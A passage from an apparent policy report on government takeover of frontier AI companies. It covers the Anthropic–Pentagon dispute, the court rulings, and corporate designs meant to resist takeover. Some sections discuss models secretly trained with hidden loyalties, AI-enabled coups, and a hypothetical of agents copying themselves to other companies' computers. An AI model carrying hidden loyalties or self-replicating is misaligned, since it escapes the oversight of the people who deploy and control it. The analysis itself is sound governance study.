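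The minister's order did not change Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia or its votes. Wingtech lost control through a separate court case, though it remained the owner. Several of Nexperia's senior managers asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which hears disputes over how companies are run, to step in. They alleged that the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had ordered more wafers than Nexperia needed from a Chinese company he controlled. On 1 October the court suspended him. Within a week it had put almost all of Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator, who could vote them, and appointed a new director with a deciding vote.

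The court acted for reasons concerning Nexperia's management and was not simply carrying out the minister's order. But the government supported the managers' request, and the two actions together gave the government most of what a change of owner would have, without anyone first having to buy the shares or pay compensation for them.

An American government could not easily copy this. Delaware judges can appoint a custodian when a company is deadlocked, but they do not normally take away a shareholder's votes just because managers doubt how the company is being run. Dutch law also lets trade unions and a public prosecutor request an inquiry into a company, while the public has no such route at a Delaware PBC. The wider Dutch access could help a mission body that its company was ignoring, but it would also help a government looking for an ally inside the company.

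Control of the votes achieved less than the Dutch government might have hoped. Nexperia finished most of its chips at a factory in China, and on 4 October China blocked the factory's exports. Carmakers in several countries warned that they might have to stop production, and Nexperia's Chinese business stopped following instructions from the Netherlands. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, though the court's measures stayed in place. A government that took over an AI company could likewise lose the cooperation of the company's staff and suppliers.

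### The proposed stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Trump described the government stakes he suggested in June 2026 as a way to make the public partners in AI, according to Lichtenberg. A few days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites an estimate that this stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. The article describes the offer as a payment to avoid attacks from Trump, and says the public probably wouldn't see much of the money.

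An unnamed source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In a TIME interview around the end of September, Trump defended the Intel purchase. When asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might" but gave no terms.

The terms of a government stake would matter more than its size. A 5% stake on terms like those of the government's Intel holding would leave the foundation and the trust with their powers over directors. A golden share like the one in US Steel could take away their control over the decisions that matter most to the mission, even if the government held no other stock.

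Even a non-voting stake could affect how the government regulated OpenAI. If the government held $42.6 billion of the company's stock and the share price fell 10% because OpenAI's safety committee delayed an important model, the government would lose more than $4 billion. Officials judging the model's safety would have a financial reason to want it released. They might still put safety first, as governments sometimes do with companies they own, but the foundation could no longer count on a regulator with no financial interest in the outcome.

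## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, officials threatened Anthropic with a compulsion order, although the government owned no part of the company. They then used their power as a customer to try to shut it out of defence work. This dispute has come closer than any other to testing how a frontier AI company with a mission body behaves under government pressure.

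### The limits and the deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

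These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so the Pentagon could have broken them without the company knowing.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. From December to March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI made possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

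The Pentagon's basic argument was reasonable. Elected officials make the law, and a company that adds its own prohibitions limits the armed forces without having been elected. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, but he disagreed that "lawful" is a sufficient limit when the law is older than the technology.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude and called their concerns understandable, but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the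 second as essential.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### The government's measures

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes.

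| Measure | Whom it restricted | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trump's order of 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, 27 February | All military contractors, even in civilian work | Lin blocked it |
| Designation under a 2011 defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin struck it down |
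| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | An appeals court upheld it |
| Export controls on two models, 12 June | Anthropic | The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June |

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have done the most damage. The cloud companies that supply Anthropic's computing power also sell to the military, so the ban, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

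Contract talks continued throughout. On 4 March, the day after the formal designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". This suggests that the Pentagon still wanted Claude and was using the designation partly to get better terms, as a government would in a contract takeover.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard its challenge to the other measures in San Francisco.

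Judge Lin suspended the government's measures against Anthropic on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had not given it a hearing first. She also found that they had ignored the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires an adversary who might sabotage a system.

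The government's evidence was thin. One business day after Hegseth announced the result, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. By then the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same limits, and had given it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

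Lin did not grant everything Anthropic asked for. Anthropic had cited the principle behind the steel seizure case of 1952 to argue that Trump had no authority to order agencies to stop buying from it, but she held that it had not shown this. She also exempted from her order anything the Federal Housing Finance Agency did as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had relied on the 2008 Act's bar on restraining a conservator, and Anthropic had not responded to that argument.

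The D.C. Circuit was less receptive from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation after weighing harm to one company's finances against interference with military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth had overreached spectacularly.

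On 25 September 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not doubt that Anthropic meant well. It held that the 2018 Act depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

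The two rulings' interpretations are therefore compatible, since they concern different statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority accepted Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive, but found no such requirement in the 2018 Act. The majority also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was involved. Henderson, dissenting, thought both laws required malice.

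The judges' readings of the facts are harder to reconcile. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Its April order had attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), whereas Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had prompted it. The majority also relied on two incidents that had troubled Lin much less. In one, Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but they were using the commercial model and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company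 had no objection.

The majority's reasoning is the more worrying of the two for a mission body. If motive is irrelevant, almost any refusal trained into a model could count as a supply-chain risk once the Pentagon wants the task done. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that on those terms no company could keep a promise to build its products safely, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. That overstates the problem a little, since a company can keep its safeguards and give up the defence work. But keeping a safeguard can now lose a company defence work, and the Pentagon has a good deal of freedom to decide how much.

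### Where the case stood in late November

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

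The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that the panel's decision could be overturned.

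In the meantime, the Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Other agencies could still buy it, and contractors could use it in civilian work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone involved. A contractor that has built Claude into its software may find it simpler to stop using Claude everywhere than to separate its defence work from the rest.

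### Who acted for Anthropic

In Lin's account of the facts, managers and staff take every action on Anthropic's side. Amodei negotiated, explained the company's reasons, met Hegseth with Heck, and announced the refusal. The account describes no action by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic's directors and trustees may still have been involved. The case was about the government's motives, so neither side had much reason to submit the company's board minutes as evidence. A chief executive who risked several billion dollars of revenue would normally consult his directors, and the trustees could have supported him without leaving any public trace. But without a public record of the trustees' role, nobody outside the company can credit the trust with the refusal.

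One of management's arguments in court was that giving up the two limits would erode the purpose for which Anthropic's founders had created the company. But Amodei had already agreed to drop most of the other restrictions, and the company's purpose clause would have allowed a board to drop these two as well.

The courts protected Anthropic because its managers had refused Hegseth's clause and sued. If Amodei had accepted the clause on 27 February, Anthropic would not have sued, and neither court would have heard anything about surveillance or autonomous weapons. The trustees could have objected only by changing directors, after the Pentagon already had what it wanted.

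### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI services contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so OpenAI presumably accepted one. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer".

Amodei dismissed this safety layer as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, which The Information, a technology news site, published on 4 March. He had just lost business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge, but few people outside the Pentagon knew its demands better. Whether he was right depends on how the layer works. Filters that OpenAI controlled could stop a prohibited use as it happened, which Anthropic's contract terms could not. But on Katsas's reasoning, filters that blocked a task the Pentagon considered authorised could justify a designation.

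Not For Private Gain asks whether the OpenAI foundation's safety committee reviewed the company's contract for military use of its models. Such a contract seems an obvious occasion for the committee to use its approval right. If the committee did review it, the foundation shares responsibility for the terms; otherwise, the approval right is narrower in practice than its wording suggests.

Michael's memorandum suggests that the committee could become a target if it used this right. He complained that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The government later explained that this referred to a December meeting at which Anthropic had said the Pentagon could telephone for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Michael treated this offer of exceptions as a claim to a veto. He could make much the same complaint about an outside committee that could halt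 a supplier's releases.

Other companies besides OpenAI reached terms with the Pentagon. By 1 May it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A mission body can at most withhold its own company's model, and doing so has much less effect when several rivals will supply theirs.

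### What investors learned

Anthropic filed its prospectus a month after losing in Washington. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put the President in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, alongside the founders' votes and the company's finances. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, investors saw a company that seemed less willing to make those sacrifices than its conduct in February suggested.

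Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. The next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The shares fell from a close of $97.17 to around $87.63 before the market opened that morning. New listings often swing, so Michael's remark may have contributed little to the fall. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, complained that the timing made the administration look badly coordinated.

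Still, the stock listing gives officials a way to pressure the company that they lacked in February. A hostile remark on television can now lower the share price within minutes, affecting every shareholder and employee, including the founders, who decide how to respond and hold a great deal of the stock. A lower price would not reduce the founders' votes, but it might make it harder for them to keep staff.

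### The White House accord

In late September 2026, within days of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It calls for each company to have an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety controls.

The government gained influence here over how boards organise themselves, which it had not sought from Anthropic in February, and it did so without buying shares or taking a vote. A golden share like the one in US Steel would bind later directors, but a company's board can abandon a voluntary committee whenever it likes. Nobody could sue if it did, unless the company had written the promise into a contract or its certificate of incorporation.

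But companies do not sign such agreements with the government on equal terms. Anthropic's directors had seen what happened when their managers refused the Pentagon, and a board that later wanted to leave the accord would have to consider whether officials might see this as more defiance. Officials' requests could also grow from small beginnings. They might ask to meet the committee, then suggest members for it, and a board could agree to each step without making a decision that looked like giving up control.

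The accord could also help a mission body. An auditor who reported to Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee would give them information that managers did not control. If the auditor reported mainly to the government, officials would benefit more. Who receives the audit and who can dismiss the auditor will therefore matter more than whether the committee exists.

### Which constraint did the work

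The two limits mattered mainly because Amodei refused to give them up, and they gave him something definite to defend. They were weak as contract terms because Anthropic could neither detect nor prevent a breach.

Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement it won in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million over two years. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day, so the whole agreement was worth little more than a day's revenue. The ban on contractors threatened far more than that, but Lin suspended it within a month. Harris and Cho report that the dispute also brought Anthropic a surge of public users. A company with the same principles but one large federal customer and no savings might have signed.

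Anthropic's technology also gave it some protection. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using it while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. A supplier is hard to exclude completely when nobody else can offer what it has. But the more the government needs a model, the more reason it has to take it, so this protection could fail in a worse crisis.

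Judge Lin stopped the government from ruining Anthropic's civilian business as punishment for speaking out, but she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else, and no judge suggested that it had to accept Anthropic's two limits. The legal protection therefore covers retaliation against a company that refuses the government's terms, but not the loss of the government as a customer. It might not cover a company that refused quietly, because Lin's free speech ruling relied on Anthropic having argued its case in public.

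No public evidence shows that Anthropic's benefit trust constrained anyone in the dispute. The trust may have had an indirect effect, since directors who answered only to investors might have pressed Amodei to settle. It may also have made no difference, because the founders had held the same views for years. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The dispute also did not test what the trustees could do alone, because they and Amodei presumably agreed.

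A government that objected to the people in charge would be a harder test. The government's lawyers came close to that objection when they told Lin that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that accepting Hegseth's clause would not have saved the company. Officials who distrust a company's leaders regardless of what they sign would naturally demand new leaders next. At Anthropic, that demand would go to the board, and so to the trustees and founders who elect it.

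### The order that never came

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 20 November, Michael was still complaining to CNBC that the Pentagon could not use Claude for uses Anthropic prohibited. He would have had no reason to complain if anyone had compelled the company to drop its limits.

The government did issue binding orders. The June export controls reportedly covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two of Anthropic's strongest models, and lasted 18 days. They restricted what Anthropic could do with its models but did not force it to hand anything over. Trump and Hegseth also demanded that Anthropic keep serving the Pentagon during the six-month phase-out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Anthropic had already offered to assist with the transition, so it did not resist that demand. According to Freedom Bunker, the military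 used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

An order under the Act would have put Anthropic in a much weaker position. The company could refuse Hegseth's clause because the worst lawful consequence was losing business, but refusing a valid order is a crime.

Complying would also have required very little of Anthropic. The Pentagon already had Claude on its systems, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. If a court had upheld an order waiving them, the Pentagon could have started the prohibited work the same day, without Anthropic retraining a model or delivering a new one. The trustees would have kept all their powers.

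## Designs meant to survive a takeover, and the case against them

Better drafting could fix some weaknesses in these structures. It could have stopped Magnum from rewriting the eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, but it could not have stopped the Pentagon from using a model already on its own computers in ways Anthropic had prohibited. Companies can adopt some of the proposed designs on their own, but others need a government to limit its own power.

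### Clauses that take effect when control changes

Many ordinary companies have rules that apply automatically when someone gains control. A lender may be able to demand repayment if the borrower gets a new owner. Under a "poison pill", once a buyer's holding passes a set limit, every other shareholder can buy new stock at a discount, which shrinks the buyer's stake.

An AI company could adapt this. Anthropic's certificate might require the company to get an independent body's consent before handing over model weights or dropping a published safeguard if any government held the Class T share or more than 10% of the votes. A government that bought shares on the market would have to accept that limit.

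The clause would not cover a government order or a gradual takeover. *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, an undated online essay, describes "soft nationalisation" as an escalating series of policy levers. Officials might ask for an auditor, then security clearances for directors, then a say over exports, without ever holding 10% of the company.

To cover a contract takeover, the drafters would have to define the trigger by what the company gives up. They could require the mission body's written approval for any government contract that waives a published safeguard. This may be the most useful clause a company could adopt on its own. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Anthropic's trust clearly has this power now. The clause would force officials to persuade the foundation or the trustees as well as the chief executive. Members of the mission body could still approve the contract out of fear,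 but they would have to sign the approval.

Congress could cancel any such clause, and it has done something similar before. The 2008 housing law let the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac enforce their contracts, even those written to end when a conservator took over.

A harsher clause could require the company to delete or publish its weights as soon as a government took control. Publishing them would give everyone a dangerous model, and deleting them in defiance of a valid order could send the engineers responsible to prison. The threat would also deter the wrong governments. Officials who cared little for procedure would secure the data centres before announcing anything, so only those who gave the company notice and time to go to court would lose the weights.

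### Mission bodies in more than one country

If one government can override a trust, one response is to put the trust under another country's law. The Dutch electronics company Philips did something like this in May 1940. As Germany invaded the Netherlands, Philips moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch territory in the Caribbean, while trusts in Britain and the United States held its businesses in those countries. German administrators ran its factories in Eindhoven but did not gain control of the British and American businesses.

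The arrangement protected only what the occupiers could not reach. Most of what a government would want from OpenAI or Anthropic is within reach of the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. A Swiss foundation could hold Anthropic's Class T share, but the models would still run mostly on American chips.

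A foreign mission body might even make a government takeover easier, because the President's emergency economic powers and his power to review foreign acquisitions both depend on a foreign interest. Anthropic's Delaware trust doesn't give him one, but a Swiss foundation that chose most of the company's directors might. He might let the foundation keep its share but forbid it to vote, or demand a golden share in return for his permission, as he did at US Steel.

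A company could instead encrypt a model's stored weights and split the key among custodians in, say, Canada, Switzerland and Japan, so that any two of them could unlock the weights together. A government that ordered only the company to hand over the weights would then get a file it couldn't read. But a company that sells access to a model has to keep a usable copy on the machines that run it, so this works only for models that are not in use.

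Spreading the company's ordinary shares among investors in many countries would make an acquisition diplomatically harder, because those investors' governments would complain about the losses. It would matter much less if the government issued an order to the company instead of acquiring it.

### Rules that travel with the model

In *AI-enabled coups*, the research organisation Forethought recommends that developers adopt a rule that their systems must not help with coups, and include it in both the terms of service for government contracts and their "model specs", the documents that describe how a model should behave.

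The company may be unable to detect a breach of such a contract term, as Anthropic was at the Pentagon. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that such contracts often require zero data retention, so the company keeps no record of what officials asked the model to do. Even if the company proved a breach, it would usually win only money, because the courts that hear contract claims against the United States rarely order the government to stop doing something.

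Trained refusals work without a lawsuit. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse to help plan mass surveillance, the refusal applies whoever owns the company and whichever agency uses the model, until someone retrains it. An agency that uses Claude through Anthropic's servers needs Anthropic's help to retrain it, but an agency with its own copy of the weights could probably remove many refusals with modest extra training. Whether the company delivers the weights or only access therefore matters more than the wording of the licence.

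Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company can lose its defence work over refusals. Refusals can also be dangerous if the company hides them. Forethought warns that a chief executive could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else could detect. A company that secretly trained its model to resist a future government owner would also be creating a secret loyalty, however good its motives. Refusals meant to outlast a takeover are much easier to defend if the company publishes them and lets outsiders test the model for undisclosed ones.

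In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a version that relies on public institutions. He wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers instead of blindly following commands. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. This is easier to justify than a company veto, because judges and legislators would hold the power. But the armed forces would have to agree to it, or Congress would have to require it.

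### Outsiders with a right to sue

Delaware law gives the public no claim against the directors of a public benefit corporation, but a company can still make an enforceable contract with an outsider. For example, Anthropic could promise a civil liberties group 30 days' notice before it dropped any published safeguard, and put $50 million into a fund for enforcing the promise. Funding enforcement in advance would spare the group the problem Ben & Jerry's directors had when they sued the owner who controlled their pay. The group would also own its claim, so a merger would not end it the way the sale of Massey ended the stockholders' suit.

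State attorneys general have staff, money and a public mandate, so they are more legitimate objectors than a private group. California could strengthen its agreement with OpenAI by asking the company to report any government demand that affected its safeguards, unless the law forbade disclosure. It could also remove the provision that ends the foundation's protections if the foundation no longer holds the Class N stock. Anthropic could sign a similar agreement.

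The weakness is that California and Delaware elect their attorneys general. One from the President's party might decline to sue, and one who opposed the President might sue over a sensible order. Giving several states the same right would make the decision to sue depend less on one politician.

Nobody with these rights could stop a valid order. An outsider could ask a judge whether the order was valid, and could object if the company gave officials more than the order required. But the outsider would first have to know that the order existed. Some technology companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular public statement that they have received no secret demands, which they stop publishing if they receive one. An AI company could do the same for orders to deliver a model, although courts have not settled whether the government could force the company to keep publishing a statement that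 was no longer true.

### Employees who could vote or leave

OpenAI's staff helped reverse a board decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, and employees could organise the same threat against a government in advance. They might pledge to resign if a government removed the mission body, provided at least half the research staff had made the same pledge, so that nobody would have to leave alone.

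AI researchers have already acted together on a large scale. According to IFP, a technology policy think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job and unvested stock. These employees also wanted the government to do more, so some of them might welcome a takeover that promised to slow the AI race.

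The threat of resignation is only as strong as the government's need for the staff. jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that AI companies increasingly resemble heavy industry, because they control so much land, electricity and computing power. A government that seized these assets would have something valuable even if every researcher left. The July letter's signatories claimed that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, AI systems will soon be able to replace the people who might resign, so the threat will weaken as the models become more powerful.

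Resignation has another cost for the mission, because the people who leave can no longer report misuse from inside.

A formal employee vote, like the one Anthropic appears to be creating with its Class E stock, could help replace directors but could not cancel a government order. In a contract takeover, employees might even vote the way the government wants, since their pay depends on the revenue that officials are threatening.

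### What Congress could write into a takeover law

A valid federal statute overrides private designs, so the most durable protection would be in the statute itself. If Congress put a company under public control, it could give directors fixed terms, order independent audits, and require the new managers to follow a purpose like Anthropic's. It could also let the old mission body choose some of the directors or sue if the managers ignored the purpose.

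*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) makes detailed suggestions for how a government project might organise itself. One is that a team separate from the people managing the risks should estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, so that nobody assesses their own work. Another is a plan for dealing with "internal power grabs", meaning attempts by insiders to seize control. This is valuable because it treats the project itself as a possible danger. But if the team estimating the risks worked only for the project's head, it could do little about a power grab by that person. Congress could fix that by making the team report to committees in both chambers.

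Protecting such officials from dismissal is harder. *Collins v. Yellen* struck down the protection Congress had given the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and the President would have a strong argument for dismissing the sole head of an AI agency too. A corporation in which he chose only a few of the directors would largely avoid this problem.

A statutory purpose would not resolve every objection to public control. Thierer of the R Street Institute argues that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up deciding which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. Managers could make these choices badly while sincerely pursuing the purpose Congress gave them.

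### The Communications Satellite Act

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a similar choice that Congress faced in the early 1960s. In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told regulators that it planned a global satellite network. Federal officials feared a monopoly that would serve rich countries and neglect the poorer ones they hoped to win over in the Cold War. The State and Justice Departments wanted public ownership, while the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long.

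The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created a private company with public duties, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT). Telecommunications carriers and the general public each got half the shares. Six of COMSAT's 15 directors represented the carriers and six represented the public. The President appointed the other three, so his appointees could not outvote either group.

Congress also gave the satellite system a mission to serve other countries' needs as well as America's, pay attention to less developed countries, and contribute to world peace. If COMSAT strayed from these purposes, the federal attorney general could ask a court to intervene. The Act gave COMSAT's directors and foreign users no similar right against the government. A takeover law for AI would need to include that right, because the government would be the party most likely to stray.

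The number of government directors also affects whether a company has constitutional duties to its users. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a dispute over an artist's political billboard, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government and so had to respect free speech. Congress had created Amtrak to serve government aims, and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An AI company with COMSAT's board would probably not count as part of the government under that test. Having fewer government directors would reduce political control of the company, but also its constitutional duties to users.

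### Intelsat's votes

COMSAT's mandate was to build the system with other countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat, an international organisation that owned the satellites while COMSAT managed them. Members contributed capital and held votes in proportion to their expected use of the network. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it.

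However, fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, European members could delay those decisions but not block them.

If an AGI project used these rules and counted cancelling a safety test as an important decision, American officials would need at least 72.6% of the votes to cancel one. An act of Congress cannot take away a foreign government's vote under a treaty, a protection that no American trust can offer. But the United States could leave the treaty and, if the chips and weights were in American data centres, keep using them. Forethought lists as an open question whether the members could enforce their agreement if one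 of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

Intelsat's members replaced their first agreement in 1973. The new one capped the American share of votes at 40%, and by 1979 COMSAT had lost its management role. The US government had expected to lose influence, and accepted this in return for a quick start and control of early decisions. It might refuse a similar deal for AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

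Intelsat was privatised in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and under competition from fibre-optic cables. Its public role had lasted 37 years, far longer than DeepMind's ethics board, but ended once the richer member countries had less reason to support it. Congress and a treaty can preserve a mission after its founders lose control, but probably only while the governments behind it still support it.

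Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* draws heavily on Intelsat. The proposal's two main aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes.

Intelsat paid outside companies to develop its technology, so OpenAI and Anthropic might survive as contractors to such a project with their boards intact. But their mission bodies would be in an awkward position, because the companies could hardly refuse the terms of the only possible customer for their most important work. The project could therefore gain control of the companies through its contracts, even though the treaty would protect its members against an American takeover.

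### One project or several

*Should there be just one western AGI project* argues that merging Western efforts would concentrate power more, because there would be no rival Western project, the rest of the world would have less access, and the work would be more closely tied to the US government. How much this matters depends partly on how well checks and balances could work inside the project and how concentrated power would become without a merger.

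The Anthropic dispute shows the trade-off. The Pentagon could buy from other companies, which made Anthropic's refusal less effective but also gave officials less reason to seize the company. If there were only one supplier, its mission body could block a dangerous use completely, but the government would then have a strong reason to remove that body.

A compromise would limit a public project to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Several companies would then train the pretrained model further and sell it. Their boards would still decide what safeguards to use and whom to sell to, as long as the project kept supplying the companies with models.

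### The case against surviving

Voters did not elect Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors and cannot remove them, but they can vote out a government that misuses AI. If a handful of trustees could stop Congress from taking control of frontier AI, their veto would be stronger than the President's, which Congress can override.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei has said he is "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders deciding the technology's future. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, an opinion writer on the progressive news site Common Dreams argued that public institutions with defined procedures and enforceable liability should govern a technology whose makers call it potentially catastrophic. He has no faith in a few executives to judge themselves, so a trust they helped design would be unlikely to reassure him.

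The designs would also obstruct a justified takeover as well as a bad one. Suppose an incident like the Hugging Face break-in were much worse, with agents copying themselves to other companies' computers while a board refused to shut them down because it did not believe the evidence. Officials might need control within hours, but they would face a consent requirement, custodians in three countries, a lawsuit and a mass resignation of staff when they needed them most. The drafters could add an emergency exception, but it would defeat the design if officials could declare the emergency themselves.

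*AI-enabled coups* also considers the threat of a chief executive who uses AI to seize power. Such an executive would want sympathetic trustees, weights stored beyond the state's reach, and staff who had promised to walk out if the government intervened. The government might then be the only institution able to stop the executive, and the company would have spent years preparing to resist government intervention.

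Resistance could also backfire. Officials who cannot get one safeguard waived may decide to take over the whole company. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, whether governments choose total state control will depend on how they perceive the risks. A company that looked impossible to control would itself seem like a risk to them.

These are very good arguments against giving any private body a permanent veto. They are weaker against a body that can only cause delay, which is all most of these designs could do to a determined government acting lawfully.

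### How a takeover can escape democratic control

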